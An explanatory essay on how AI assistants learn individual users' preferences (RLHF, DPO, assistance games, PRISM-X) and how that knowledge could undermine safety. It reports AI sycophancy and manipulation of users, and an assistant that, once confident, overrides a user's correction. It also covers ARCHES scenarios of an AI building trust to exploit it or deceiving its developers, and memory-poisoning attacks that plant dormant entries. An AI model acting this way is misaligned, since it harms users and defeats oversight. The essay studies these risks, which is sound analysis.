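# How AI assistants learn individual users' preferences, and how that learning can be used against safety

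## What it means for an assistant to learn one person's preferences

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini increasingly adapt to the individual who is using them. They do this through preference learning, which means inferring what people want from their ratings, choices, words or behaviour, in a form a machine can act on. Personalisation is the next step, in which an assistant changes its behaviour towards one user because of what it knows or infers about them. This appeals to users because few people enjoy explaining themselves again in every conversation. But the same knowledge can be used for other purposes, and since 2020 some safety researchers have argued that progress in preference learning may do little to make AI safer, or may make it less safe.

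Over a few weeks of chatting, an assistant might learn that a user likes short answers and worries about money. It can then get to the answer sooner, and mention a cancellation fee before she signs up for something. But the same facts could be used against her, depending on who acts on them and for whose benefit. Short answers leave things out, and a seller would be glad if they left out the cancellation fee. A lender would pay to know who is anxious about money this month.

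### What people say and what they choose

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Nobody can observe the ranking directly, so a system has to infer it from evidence. Stated preferences are what people say they want, in a survey, a settings page or an instruction to keep things brief. Revealed preferences are what their clicks, replies and purchases suggest they want. According to the summary of the economics in *Alignment Revisited* (2025), statements lean towards ideals and socially acceptable answers, while choices show what people do when they face a trade-off. Assistants have plenty of both kinds of evidence. *Personalization Meets Safety* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists pairwise choices, ratings, clicks, corrections and chat history among the signals. A user who edits an assistant's draft is correcting it, and an assistant that can shop also sees purchases.

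People's statements and choices can differ simply because people are bad at writing down what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and ends up with a non-refundable ticket and an extremely long layover. In their experiment, 267 adults in the United States each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI how to choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the person's choices, another received the instructions, and both predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the copy with the instructions.

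Three points is a small difference, and instructions written by an AI in the same situation did about as well as the choice data, so the problem was how participants wrote their instructions. More notably, two past choices were enough to match a participant's written instructions. Participants also had little idea which method suited them. When Ellis and Huang asked them to hand their decisions to one of the two copies, they picked the better one about half the time.

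*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied chat preferences using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In it, 1,396 people first rated how much qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety mattered to them, then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. Length, which the survey had left out, had the strongest association with the scores. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with about 5.6 extra points on a 100-point scale. Participants' relative priorities among the surveyed qualities did not predict how much weight they gave to length, but people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones. So the user in the example probably tells an assistant more by typing "shorter, please" than by ranking abstract qualities in a survey.

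### From comparisons to a reward model

Most training methods start from comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A reward model, which is a model trained to predict how much people will like a response, turns many such picks into a score r for each answer. The usual link between scores and picks is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

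The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so it can turn the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

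Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to change how a language model writes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the outputs of several models, and OpenAI used their rankings, on about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model. Finally, the language model answered fresh prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm shifted the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) towards answers that scored well. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting away from the starting model, because a reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike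 its training data. The contractors preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues specify that they fitted the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers. Chen and colleagues class much the same kind of judgement as revealed preferences. Ratings fit both categories, because a rating is both a remark about an answer and a choice among answers.

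Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the goal that RLHF pursues, a high score minus β times the drift from the starting model, where β sets how heavily drift counts. The best possible model for that goal gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β). Rearranging the equation gives the score in terms of the two models' probabilities:

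r = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt

Only the differences between scores matter, so the shared term cancels. A developer can therefore put the model's own probabilities into the 1952 formula and train on the comparisons directly. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the steps are larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The method did at least as well as RLHF on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Both methods are forms of preference fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights so that it produces the kind of response people preferred in collected comparisons or ratings.

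### One model for two people

The formula doesn't specify whose comparisons to use. Developers have mostly pooled feedback, combining the ratings or behaviour of many users to train one model for everyone. To see the drawback of pooling, suppose user A prefers the shorter of two answers 9 times in 10, user B prefers the longer one 9 times in 10, and each supplies the same number of comparisons. For the formula to give a probability of 0.9, the gap must be the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, or about 2.2.

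| Comparisons in the training data | How often the short answer wins | r(short) − r(long) |
|---|---|---|
| User A only | 90 percent | +2.2 |
| User B only | 10 percent | −2.2 |
| Both together | 50 percent | 0 |

A group of people with no opinion about length would also produce a gap of zero. A and B both have opinions about length, but the pooled scores cannot show this because the training data no longer include who was asking. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) bases its case on this point, arguing that averaging serves an "average user" who matches no real person.

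An uneven split treats the minority worse. Gârbacea imagines 60 percent of raters preferring direct answers and 40 percent preferring answers with careful caveats, which the formula converts to a gap of about 0.4. If the starting model gives the two kinds of answer equally often and β is 0.1, the best model for the RLHF goal gives the direct answer about 98 percent of the time, so the raters who prefer caveats would rarely get them. A larger β would lower that percentage.

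Training a separate model for each person avoids this in theory, and partly in practice. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight personalisation methods and found that one reward model per person was a strong baseline, though a method that also learned from other users beat it by up to 6 percent. But two of its three datasets used simulated users with perfectly consistent tastes. Real people provide less evidence, and it is messier. The PRISM participants held a median of six conversations each. When Chen and colleagues tried a dozen ways of adding personal information to a pooled model, the best improved its predictions by 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model without personal information improved them by 1.11. The participants did differ in stable ways, especially over length, but six conversations were too few to determine any one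 person's taste.

An assistant can personalise in two ways. The first is to add information about the user to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, without changing the model's weights. This information may come from a user profile, which is everything a system has recorded or inferred about one user, or from memory, which is stored notes, summaries or past chats that the assistant draws on later. The second is to change the weights, for instance by training on one person's ratings, sometimes with a user embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents that person. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, consider it impractical to store even a small set of extra weights for every user. Gârbacea is more hopeful, and points to software that already serves thousands of such sets from a single graphics processor.

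### Sycophancy, engagement and manipulation

Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. Agreement alone is not sycophancy, because users are often right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, and that people were more likely to prefer a response when it matched the user's views. This pointed to pooled feedback as a major cause. The findings of Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, qualify that explanation. In three large sets of human comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one (by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points), and the effect was often largest where the user deserved agreement.

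Personalisation had a larger effect in their tests. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Knowledge of the user can't fully explain this, because a conversation with a different invented person also raised it. User ratings may be a poor way to detect these effects. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people judge chatbot conversations and found three strands in their perceptions: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Participants viewed obsequious chatbots unfavourably but excited ones favourably.

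Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by things like conversation length, replies and return visits. Companies can easily collect this data from everyone, so it is tempting to use it as a measure of what users want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that tries to serve its users but sees only their engagement, and whose users make choices in the moment that they would not endorse on reflection. In the model, some content changes that raise engagement leave users happier, while others leave them worse off. Some users have long sessions and get almost nothing from them. The platform cannot tell these cases apart from engagement data alone.

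Manipulation means influencing someone by exploiting weaknesses or hiding relevant facts, in a way the person would object to if they understood it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and lets the person weigh them, from coercion, which forcibly restricts someone's options, and from nudging, which rearranges how the options appear. The paper treats deception as the kind of manipulation that creates a false belief. For example, an assistant could rationally persuade the user with money worries by telling her that a rival plan costs less. Timing a loan offer for the evening when her messages sound most anxious would be manipulation, even if every word of the offer is true.

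Real cases are harder to sort, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the boundary between manipulation and legitimate influence is itself in question. Akbulut and colleagues address part of this difficulty by separating two harms. The first is bypassing someone's judgement, which is a harm whether or not it works. The second is a change in the person's beliefs or behaviour that leaves them worse off. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much participants' beliefs or behaviour changed, so counting tactics cannot replace measuring effects on people.

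Research on preference learning is dual use, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful ends. Luo and colleagues cite an evaluation across seven sensitive domains in which giving models context about the user raised their safety scores by 43.2 percent, presumably because safe advice on something like a drug dose depends on who is taking it. But Dong and colleagues found that adapting reward models to individual tastes could cut their scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20 percent, even though no one intended harm.

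### Who turns the knowledge against the user

Learning what people want can reduce safety through the system itself, through its operator or through an outsider.

An assistant can exploit a user without anyone having planned it. If training rewards approval or long conversations, and flattery produces them, training will favour flattery. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats this as a matter of incentives, which can exist regardless of anyone's intent. A recommender system, for example, may gain engagement by making its users more predictable. Pooled feedback is enough to cause the problem, since a model can learn to flatter people in general without information about any particular user. If it also has information about an individual, it can learn what works on that person.

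The operator, the company that runs the assistant, can exploit users on purpose. It holds their profiles, writes the assistant's standing instructions and chooses which behavior to reward in training. Gârbacea describes a gradual form of this, in which a system shifts what its users want in commercially or politically valuable directions. The company could then say, accurately, that it gives people what they want. An advertiser who buys influence over an assistant's answers also works through the operator.

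Outsiders can copy a profile, infer sensitive facts from how an assistant responds, or write to its memory without any such permission. Luo and colleagues describe attacks that use innocent-looking exchanges to add an entry to the memory store, where it goes unnoticed until a related question activates it.

These problems need different remedies, because a better training objective won't stop a thief and good security won't stop an operator who already has access. It can be difficult to work out which remedy an incident needs. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-day workshop of 30 specialists, points out that one deployed assistant may combine a base model, plug-ins, a search system and a user's memory, all from different suppliers. If such an assistant gives the worried user bad financial advice, the logs that would show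 why may belong to a company she has never heard of.

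## The 2020 argument that preference learning can reduce safety, and the replies

Preference learning began in safety research as an answer to a problem with written goals. A machine that pursues a goal exactly as its designer wrote it can do things the designer never wanted. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives two well-known examples. A cleaning robot that earns points for picking up dirt could spill the dirt and pick it up again. A program that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Nobody can list in advance everything a machine should leave alone, so some researchers proposed giving it no fixed goal and having it learn what people want over time.

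### Assistance games

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues gave this proposal a mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Later papers call it an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world, and the game has these parts:

- a set of states the world can be in, and the actions open to each player
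- a set of possible preferences, of which one, written θ, is the person's own, and only the person sees it
- a reward function R, which turns the current state, both players' actions and θ into a single number that both players receive
- a prior, meaning a probability for each possible θ before play begins, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

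The players try to maximize the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀ is the reward at the first step and R₁ the reward at the second. Both receive the same reward, so the robot can't gain by working against the person. The robot gains by learning θ and the person gains by making θ easy to learn, so designers don't have to program teaching or learning as separate goals.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a version in which the person moves first on each turn and the robot acts after seeing the move. The robot's current estimate of θ affects what it does next, so the person's best move depends on both that estimate and her own preferences. This makes her behaviour harder to interpret. A user who types "shorter, please" may want a very short answer, or a medium-length one from an assistant that has been giving long answers.

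The safety benefit depends on the robot being uncertain about θ. Suppose an assistant could move the user with money worries to a cheaper phone plan. The switch is worth +10 to her if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't, and the assistant estimates a 70 percent chance that she wants it.

| Option | Expected value to the user |
|---|---|
| Switch without asking | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
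| Ask, and do as she says | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

Asking scores higher because she blocks the change of plan exactly when it would hurt her. The same reasoning covers an off switch. Her reaching for it is evidence that the robot is doing something she doesn't want, so a robot that shares her score does better by letting her press it. But if the assistant is already certain that she wants the new plan, acting and asking are both worth 10. It would learn nothing from her answer, so it no longer has a mathematical reason to wait for it.

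Real people sometimes give wrong answers. If she answers wrongly a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 7 − 13e, which still beats acting alone as long as e is below about 46 percent. If the assistant studies her for months and its confidence rises to 99 percent, acting alone is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so asking is better only if she errs less than about 2 percent of the time. Better learning therefore reduces the assistant's reason to defer. This does little harm if the 99 percent is accurate, but if it isn't, the assistant will overrule her in cases where she was right.

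Critch and Krueger list related limits. Carey showed in 2017 that a robot may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. Milli and colleagues pointed out the same year that too much uncertainty makes a robot perform poorly. In 2019, Milli and Dragan found that robots did better when they took people's actions literally than when they assumed people were trying to teach them, even when people were.

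In an assistance game, a machine learns about one person and acts while still unsure what she wants. Today's assistants mostly don't work this way. RLHF usually relies on feedback pooled from many people and treats the reward model's scores as though they were the preferences themselves. The argument that uncertainty makes a machine accept correction therefore offers little reassurance about an assistant that has simply become better at pleasing people.

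### What Critch and Krueger warned about

Andrew Critch and David Krueger published ARCHES in mid-2020, when Critch worked at Russell's own research centre in Berkeley and Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They considered how each of 29 directions in AI research could help or harm existential safety, by which they meant preventing human extinction. Every entry discusses side effects, because they thought computer scientists rarely wrote about the damage their own work might do. ARCHES presents these side effects as possibilities to avoid and doesn't predict that they will happen.

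Preference learning is the sixth direction, and Critch and Krueger think powerful AI will need it. They compare the problem to a chief executive asking an employee to help raise profits. She hopes he won't hack a competitor's bank account or plot to replace her, but she can't list everything she doesn't want him to do, so he has to infer it.

Their warning, a single paragraph long, is that AI systems or institutions with a very precise understanding of what people want could use it against them. Satisfying someone's short-term preferences could be part of a longer plan to win her trust and exploit it in ways she later regrets. An assistant that gives the worried user six months of good advice about her bills could then use her trust to recommend a bad loan in the seventh. Neither she nor an auditor could detect the plan from the first six months, because an honest assistant would have given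 the same advice.

To prevent this, Critch and Krueger suggest measures to ensure that developers usually or always deploy preference learning "within a preference alignment methodology". They use "preference alignment" to mean both learning what a user wants and acting to satisfy it. This is a sensible rule for developers who want to follow it, but a published method for inferring preferences works equally well for a company that sells the inferences. The rule also doesn't specify which preferences count, since the assistant in the example satisfied the user's preferences for six months.

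The same difficulty arose in a 2025 exchange between philosophers about personalised AI advisers. Queloz had objected that such advisers could manipulate their users where power is unequal. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replied that his blueprint for an adviser should rule out interference by third parties if people follow it. However, a company that profits from such interference has a motive to disregard the blueprint.

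Preference learning needs models of what people believe and of how they think, which are the seventh and eighth directions in ARCHES. Critch and Krueger give the example of a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a known allergy. An observer who can model the doctor's beliefs will suspect that she doesn't know about the allergy, and ask, whereas one who assumes she knows has to conclude that she wants to harm the patient or that the allergy has gone. ARCHES writes the general problem as B(p) = b, where B is the process that turns a person's preferences p into behaviour b. A preference learner sees b and has to infer p, which requires a good model of B, including the person's beliefs, memory and attention.

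A system can also use a model of B to predict what someone will do after seeing a particular message, and then search for a message that produces the desired behaviour. Critch and Krueger warn that any sufficiently detailed model of a person could be used to deceive her, by working out what she would need to see or hear to be convinced. They also warn of manipulation, and point to social media platforms that model their users to keep them engaged. Their extreme cases are an AI that can deceive or manipulate all of society, and one that tricks its own developers into releasing it too early.

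They add a less obvious risk. An independent regulator could test a new AI system on simulated people, provided the developer had never seen the simulations. If detailed models of people were public, a developer could tune its system to pass the test without making it safe more generally. Seemingly harmless research on predicting human behaviour could therefore weaken a safety test, even if no one used it to manipulate users.

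These warnings apply both to pooled feedback and to learning about one person. In 2020 there was little evidence that an individual profile makes manipulation more effective. ARCHES gives a mechanism by which it could and one commercial example. Since then, experiments on AI persuasion have begun to measure how much more persuasive AI is when it has personal information about someone.

### A score of 1 out of 10

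Later in 2020 Critch published a companion post in which he scored ten existing research areas on helpfulness, educational value and neglect. He called the scores entirely subjective and said he had made them with almost no deference to other researchers. Helpfulness is his estimate of how much contributions to an area would help existential safety, given everyone who might use the results and not only people who care about safety. Educational value is how much a safety-minded researcher would learn from working in the area. Neglect is how far the area's technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks necessary.

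| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Computational social choice studies algorithms for making group decisions from information about individuals. Interpretability is research on making an AI system's reasoning understandable to people.

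A score of 1 is low but not negative. Unlike the warning in ARCHES, the argument behind the score has almost nothing to do with exploited trust. Critch distinguishes alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what some person or institution wants, from existential safety. A world full of aligned systems could still end in disaster, just as drivers who each get to work on time together pollute the air. In a podcast interview that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he said he thought extinction was most likely to come from side effects of this kind, between systems that serve different people and nobody designed to fit together. He compared it to a medical bill that goes wrong between a doctor, an office administrator and an insurer, even though none of them wanted the patient to go without care.

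Critch describes preference learning as involving one person and one machine, so it does not directly address those interactions. He expects little from further work on it because its most likely use is in consumer products and advertising, industry will fund it anyway, and progress in alignment brings powerful systems into use sooner.

### Consumer products and advertising

Critch argued that people will mostly use preference learning to model consumers "just well enough" to make products they want to use and advertisements they want to click on. He predicted that the field would take off in the 2020s and 2030s, and compared his worry to one he had about deep learning in 2011. The prediction of a take-off has held up well. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences within two years, and preference fine-tuning became a standard step in making a commercial assistant.

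However, a technique used mostly to sell products could still matter for existential safety if it also helped stop a powerful system from doing something nobody wanted. Critch grants part of this. He writes that if people want machines to respect human preferences, including the preference to go on existing, the machines may need to understand those preferences in a form they can act on. He therefore gives the area 4 out of 10 for educational value, and he suggests that researchers who care about existential safety can direct their use of preference learning toward it.

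Critch gives human-robot interaction a 6, five points more than preference learning, although it also studies one person and one machine and he notes that some of its research aims directly at deceiving people. He does so partly because working with real people makes researchers think about their desires and vulnerabilities, and partly because he trusts his readers to avoid the deceptive work. A careful researcher could avoid such work in preference learning too. The difference in scores therefore seems to depend a good deal on Critch's view of how each field's researchers think, and less on what the techniques can do.

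### Work that industry will fund anyway

Critch makes a strong case that companies will pay for preference learning. He points out that advertisers have always needed it, and in the Future of Life Institute interview he described the Netflix challenge, a contest to predict how customers would rate films, as an alignment problem. A company that can find out what customers want can sell it to them. He concluded that alignment for a single customer is too profitable to be neglected.

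But this argument weakens the charge that researchers add to the harm. Suppose a paper introduces a useful technique one month before some company would have found it. The paper then causes only the good and harm that the technique does in that month. If the company would have found it the same day, the paper causes neither. So the more certain Critch is that industry would do the work anyway, the less strongly he can claim that researchers who do it are bringing dangerous systems closer.

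The part of the argument that still holds is about how researchers spend their time. Someone who cares about extinction and works on a problem that companies are about to solve could have worked on one that companies will ignore. That is a good reason for a low score, even if no one's research has caused harm.

There is also evidence that industry alone would not have done all the work on preference learning, or not as soon. Critch rated the field's neglect at 5 out of 10 in 2015 and 1 by 2020. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues, several of whom worked on AI safety, published a paper on training AI systems from human preferences. Critch lists it among the works worth studying, and OpenAI's InstructGPT built on the same approach. If the field was as neglected in 2015 as Critch's rating suggests, the people who worked on it then probably made commercial assistants arrive sooner, along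 with whatever safety the method provides, though nobody has measured how much sooner.

The profit motive also applies to only part of preference learning. Netflix has an obvious reason to predict what a customer will watch tonight, but a much weaker one to find out whether she'll be glad tomorrow that she watched it. Companies could spend heavily on the first kind of preference learning and badly neglect the second.

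### Faster deployment and less time for treaties

Only the last of the three reasons makes preference learning look harmful. Critch argues that progress in alignment hastens the release of powerful AI, which leaves society less time to negotiate international treaties on its use. He applies this to alignment research in general, including preference learning.

Commenters on the post questioned Critch about how companies decide when to release a product. They were discussing robustness, which also scored 1, but the discussion also applies to preference learning. In Critch's view, a company launches a product when it reaches a fixed level of reliability. If research makes that level easier to reach, the product launches sooner but is no more reliable at launch. One commenter suggested that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company launches when reliability and speed add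 up to 10. If reliability becomes easier to achieve, the company might launch with a reliability of 7 and a speed of 3, instead of 5 and 5, and the public gets a safer product. Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that he could treat it as the only factor.

Neither of them offered data on actual launches. For assistants, Critch seems right about preferences that users notice at once, since a product that keeps getting them wrong won't sell. The argument seems less convincing for preferences that show up slowly, such as not wanting to depend on the product. A company can launch without satisfying those, so research on them could change what it releases as well as when. How much the lost time for treaties matters also depends on whether governments would use it, and Critch doesn't estimate how many months would be lost.

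The larger disagreement was about what is most likely to go wrong. Critch had said that alignment could serve existential safety either as a metaphor for making AI's global effects compatible with human survival, or by giving people aligned AI that they could use to govern dangerous technology. He thought the metaphor ignored the complications of having many people and many AI systems, and that using AI to govern technology came close to taking over the world in order to make it safer. A commenter replied that he had left out the standard concern, which is that AI systems may end up trying to do things that no one wants. This could be very bad if they are much more capable than people, and giving developers better control over what their systems try to do reduces that risk directly. The commenter also doubted that using aligned AI required a takeover, since it could also help people negotiate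 and draft agreements.

Critch answered that strengthening every individual with a loyal machine doesn't automatically make society healthier, and could speed up its decline. He wanted AI systems to fit into society, meaning that outsiders could see what the systems were doing and check that it was fair. He thought catastrophe was more likely to come from failures of this sort than from individual systems that disobey their users or creators.

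Another commenter nearly agreed with Critch about incentives but reached the opposite conclusion. They thought commercial pressure to make AI do what people want was strong, so they put the risk of an existential failure of alignment at only 10 percent if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. They were also more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would handle the rest. Ten percent is still a very large risk for a problem that industry is expected to solve. Readers who accept that figure and trust institutions should rate alignment work, including preference learning, far above 1 out of 10, while those who think companies will solve alignment and governments will fail should side with Critch.

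Critch developed his side of this in a 2021 follow-up post about how many interacting institutions and AI systems could drive humanity extinct without any one of them being to blame. He said such failures made up most of the extinction risk he saw from advanced AI. He also complained that when he said alignment wasn't the most valuable thing to work on at the margin, readers thought he was telling them not to work on it. A commenter pointed out that he had advised deep-thinking researchers against spending their effort on making alignment work better or take fewer resources, and that this was pretty similar to telling them not to work on it.

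### Fairness, group decisions and preferences on reflection

Some replies accepted Critch's priorities and argued that preference learning serves them. He had written that the most useful thing computer scientists can do for existential safety is to anticipate what the public and governments will demand of AI, and to show in advance that companies can meet those demands. A commenter observed that the demands will usually be vague, such as "be fair" or "don't trick people into thinking you are human", and that no one can program these phrases directly. A natural way to meet such a demand is to collect examples of behaviour that does and doesn't satisfy it, train the system on people's judgements of those examples, and check that the training holds up in new situations. The training step uses the same methods as preference learning. On this view, preference learning, which Critch scored at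 1, supplies tools to the areas he scored at 6 and 7.

Another commenter made a similar point about the fields Critch favoured. People's ideas of fairness probably don't reduce to a neat formula, so fairness research will need ways to learn them, and an algorithm that makes decisions for a group needs information about what the members want. The commenter conceded that other incentives might produce the necessary progress anyway. That is a fair concession for everyday tastes, but it is harder to see who would pay to learn what people think about a just distribution of medical care.

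Learning what several people want also brings a problem that a single user doesn't pose. In July 2020, weeks after ARCHES appeared, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell co-wrote, extended assistance games to many people. It studies a robot that watches each person act and then tries to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. People who know this have a reason to mislead the robot. Suppose an office system watches two workers set the thermostat and then adopts the average. One wants 20 degrees and the other 24. If both are honest, they get 22. If the first sets it to 16 during the learning period, the average is 20, the temperature he wanted.

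He does have to sit in a 16-degree office while the system learns. Fickinger and colleagues examine how far sacrifices like this discourage people from misleading the robot, and propose a method that uses shared control of the system to learn preferences and serve the group. Their work partly answers Critch's complaint that the field looks only at one person and one machine. It also shows why the answer will remain incomplete, since voting theorems limit what any rule for combining preferences can achieve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that even supporters of the preference-based approach list social choice among its problems.

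In the most interesting reply, a commenter asked whether Critch's scepticism extended to preferences on reflection, meaning what a person would want after thinking it over with enough time and information. A user might click on a loan advertisement at midnight but, on reflection, want never to see one again. A system that learned only her clicks would show her more of them, whereas learning her considered view would lead it to show none. The commenter suggested that AI able to capture such preferences could help solve many of the other problems on Critch's list. ARCHES includes a similar research direction, on AI that helps people deliberate.

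Both of Critch's main reasons are weaker here. An advertiser gains little from learning that a customer would rather not see the advertisement, so industry may well neglect this work. Knowing someone's considered goals also seems less useful for exploiting her than knowing her impulses, although a patient manipulator could use both. But considered goals are harder to learn from evidence, because clicks are recorded and nobody can observe what a user would have concluded after a month of reflection. A system that is supposed to know her considered wishes better than she does could also ignore what she asks for on those grounds, which is the problem raised earlier by the overconfident assistant and the phone plan.

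### Personalisation within bounds

Critch scored research fields but did not say what a company should do once it can learn each user's tastes. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues addressed that question in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. They accept that a single model trained on pooled feedback can't represent everyone, and that people can legitimately disagree about how an assistant should talk and which values it should reflect. They also think that letting an assistant adapt without limit poses risks to individuals and society. They propose that the law set the outer limits, the company add its own restrictions, and users adjust the assistant within those limits.

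The layers work well when a user wants something harmful, because the company and the law can both block the request. They offer less protection when the company exploits the user, because the company writes the middle layer and only the law can stop it from using the user's profile for its own commercial interests.

In the June 2026 paper arguing for personal over pooled preferences, Gârbacea supports personalisation more strongly but also concedes more about its dangers. A model that knows a user's values, biases and emotional weak points could write the message most likely to persuade her, whereas ordinary advertising has to appeal to many people at once. Gârbacea still thinks the risks are manageable, and replies that forcing everyone to use a system built for the majority is also manipulation, because it makes people more alike. This stretches the meaning of "manipulation" too far, since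 a single model for everyone may serve minorities badly and narrow public opinion without hiding anything or exploiting anyone's weaknesses. The paper's better argument is that pooled training overlooks minority tastes.

Several of the safeguards Gârbacea proposes would help against the abuse Critch and Krueger described. Users could view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. Developers would write preference models in a form people can inspect, and hire testers to try to use personalisation against users. A system unsure whether a user wanted a long or a short answer would ask, as the robot in an assistance game would.

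The limits fall into three groups. An assistant may personalise style, tone, length and level of expertise, because these mainly affect the user. Personalisation requires transparency, user control and active checks when it involves sensitive or value-laden topics, vulnerable people or emotionally charged situations. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm other people must stay the same for everyone.

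This sorts behaviour by subject, but much manipulation happens through style. An answer's tone, the order of its facts and how much it leaves out can all change a user's decision, even when every sentence is accurate. An assistant could even leave out a cancellation fee and count the omission as respecting the user's preference for short answers.

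## PRISM-X: training a model on individual users' ratings

Hannah Rose Kirk, who proposed those layers of limits in 2024, later helped test the effects of training a model on individual users' preferences. For *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained one model on individual users' ratings and another on the same ratings pooled, then asked people who had given the ratings to talk to both. People preferred both models to the starting model, and both flattered them more. They rated the individually trained model only slightly higher than the one trained on pooled ratings.

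### How a model learns a user embedding

The ratings came from PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. The full dataset covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each training example contained a prompt, a preferred answer, a rejected answer and the identity of the person who judged the answers.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Those numbers don't have to correspond to a real word. Kirk and colleagues could therefore represent each user as a block of ten artificial tokens, which the model processes as if they were text. Training worked like this:

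1. The researchers created ten components, each of them a block of ten artificial tokens. All users share these components.
2. Each user got ten weights, one per component. Multiplying every component by its weight and adding the results gives the user's embedding: e = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₁₀V₁₀, where V stands for a component and w for a weight.
3. The embedding went in front of the prompt, and the model calculated how probable it found the preferred and the rejected answer.
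4. A learning algorithm adjusted the user's weights, the shared components and the language model together, so that the preferred answer became more probable relative to the rejected one.

Only the ten weights are specific to each user. If a component happened to make answers shorter, the user who keeps typing "shorter, please" would end up with a large weight on it. Because the components are shared, someone who has given only a few ratings benefits from everyone else's. But ten numbers have to capture everything that distinguishes her from other users. Nobody can read those numbers as they could read a written profile, so it is hard to give users the right to check and correct what a system has learned about them.

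The training objective is personalised direct preference optimisation, or P-DPO, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. Ordinary DPO looks at how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer compared with the rejected one. Call that margin m(u) when the embedding u is in front of the prompt:

m(u) = log(new / starting probability of the preferred answer) − log(new / starting probability of the rejected answer)

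For each pair of answers, P-DPO minimises

loss = −α × log sigmoid(β × m(user)) − (1 − α) × log sigmoid(β × m(generic))

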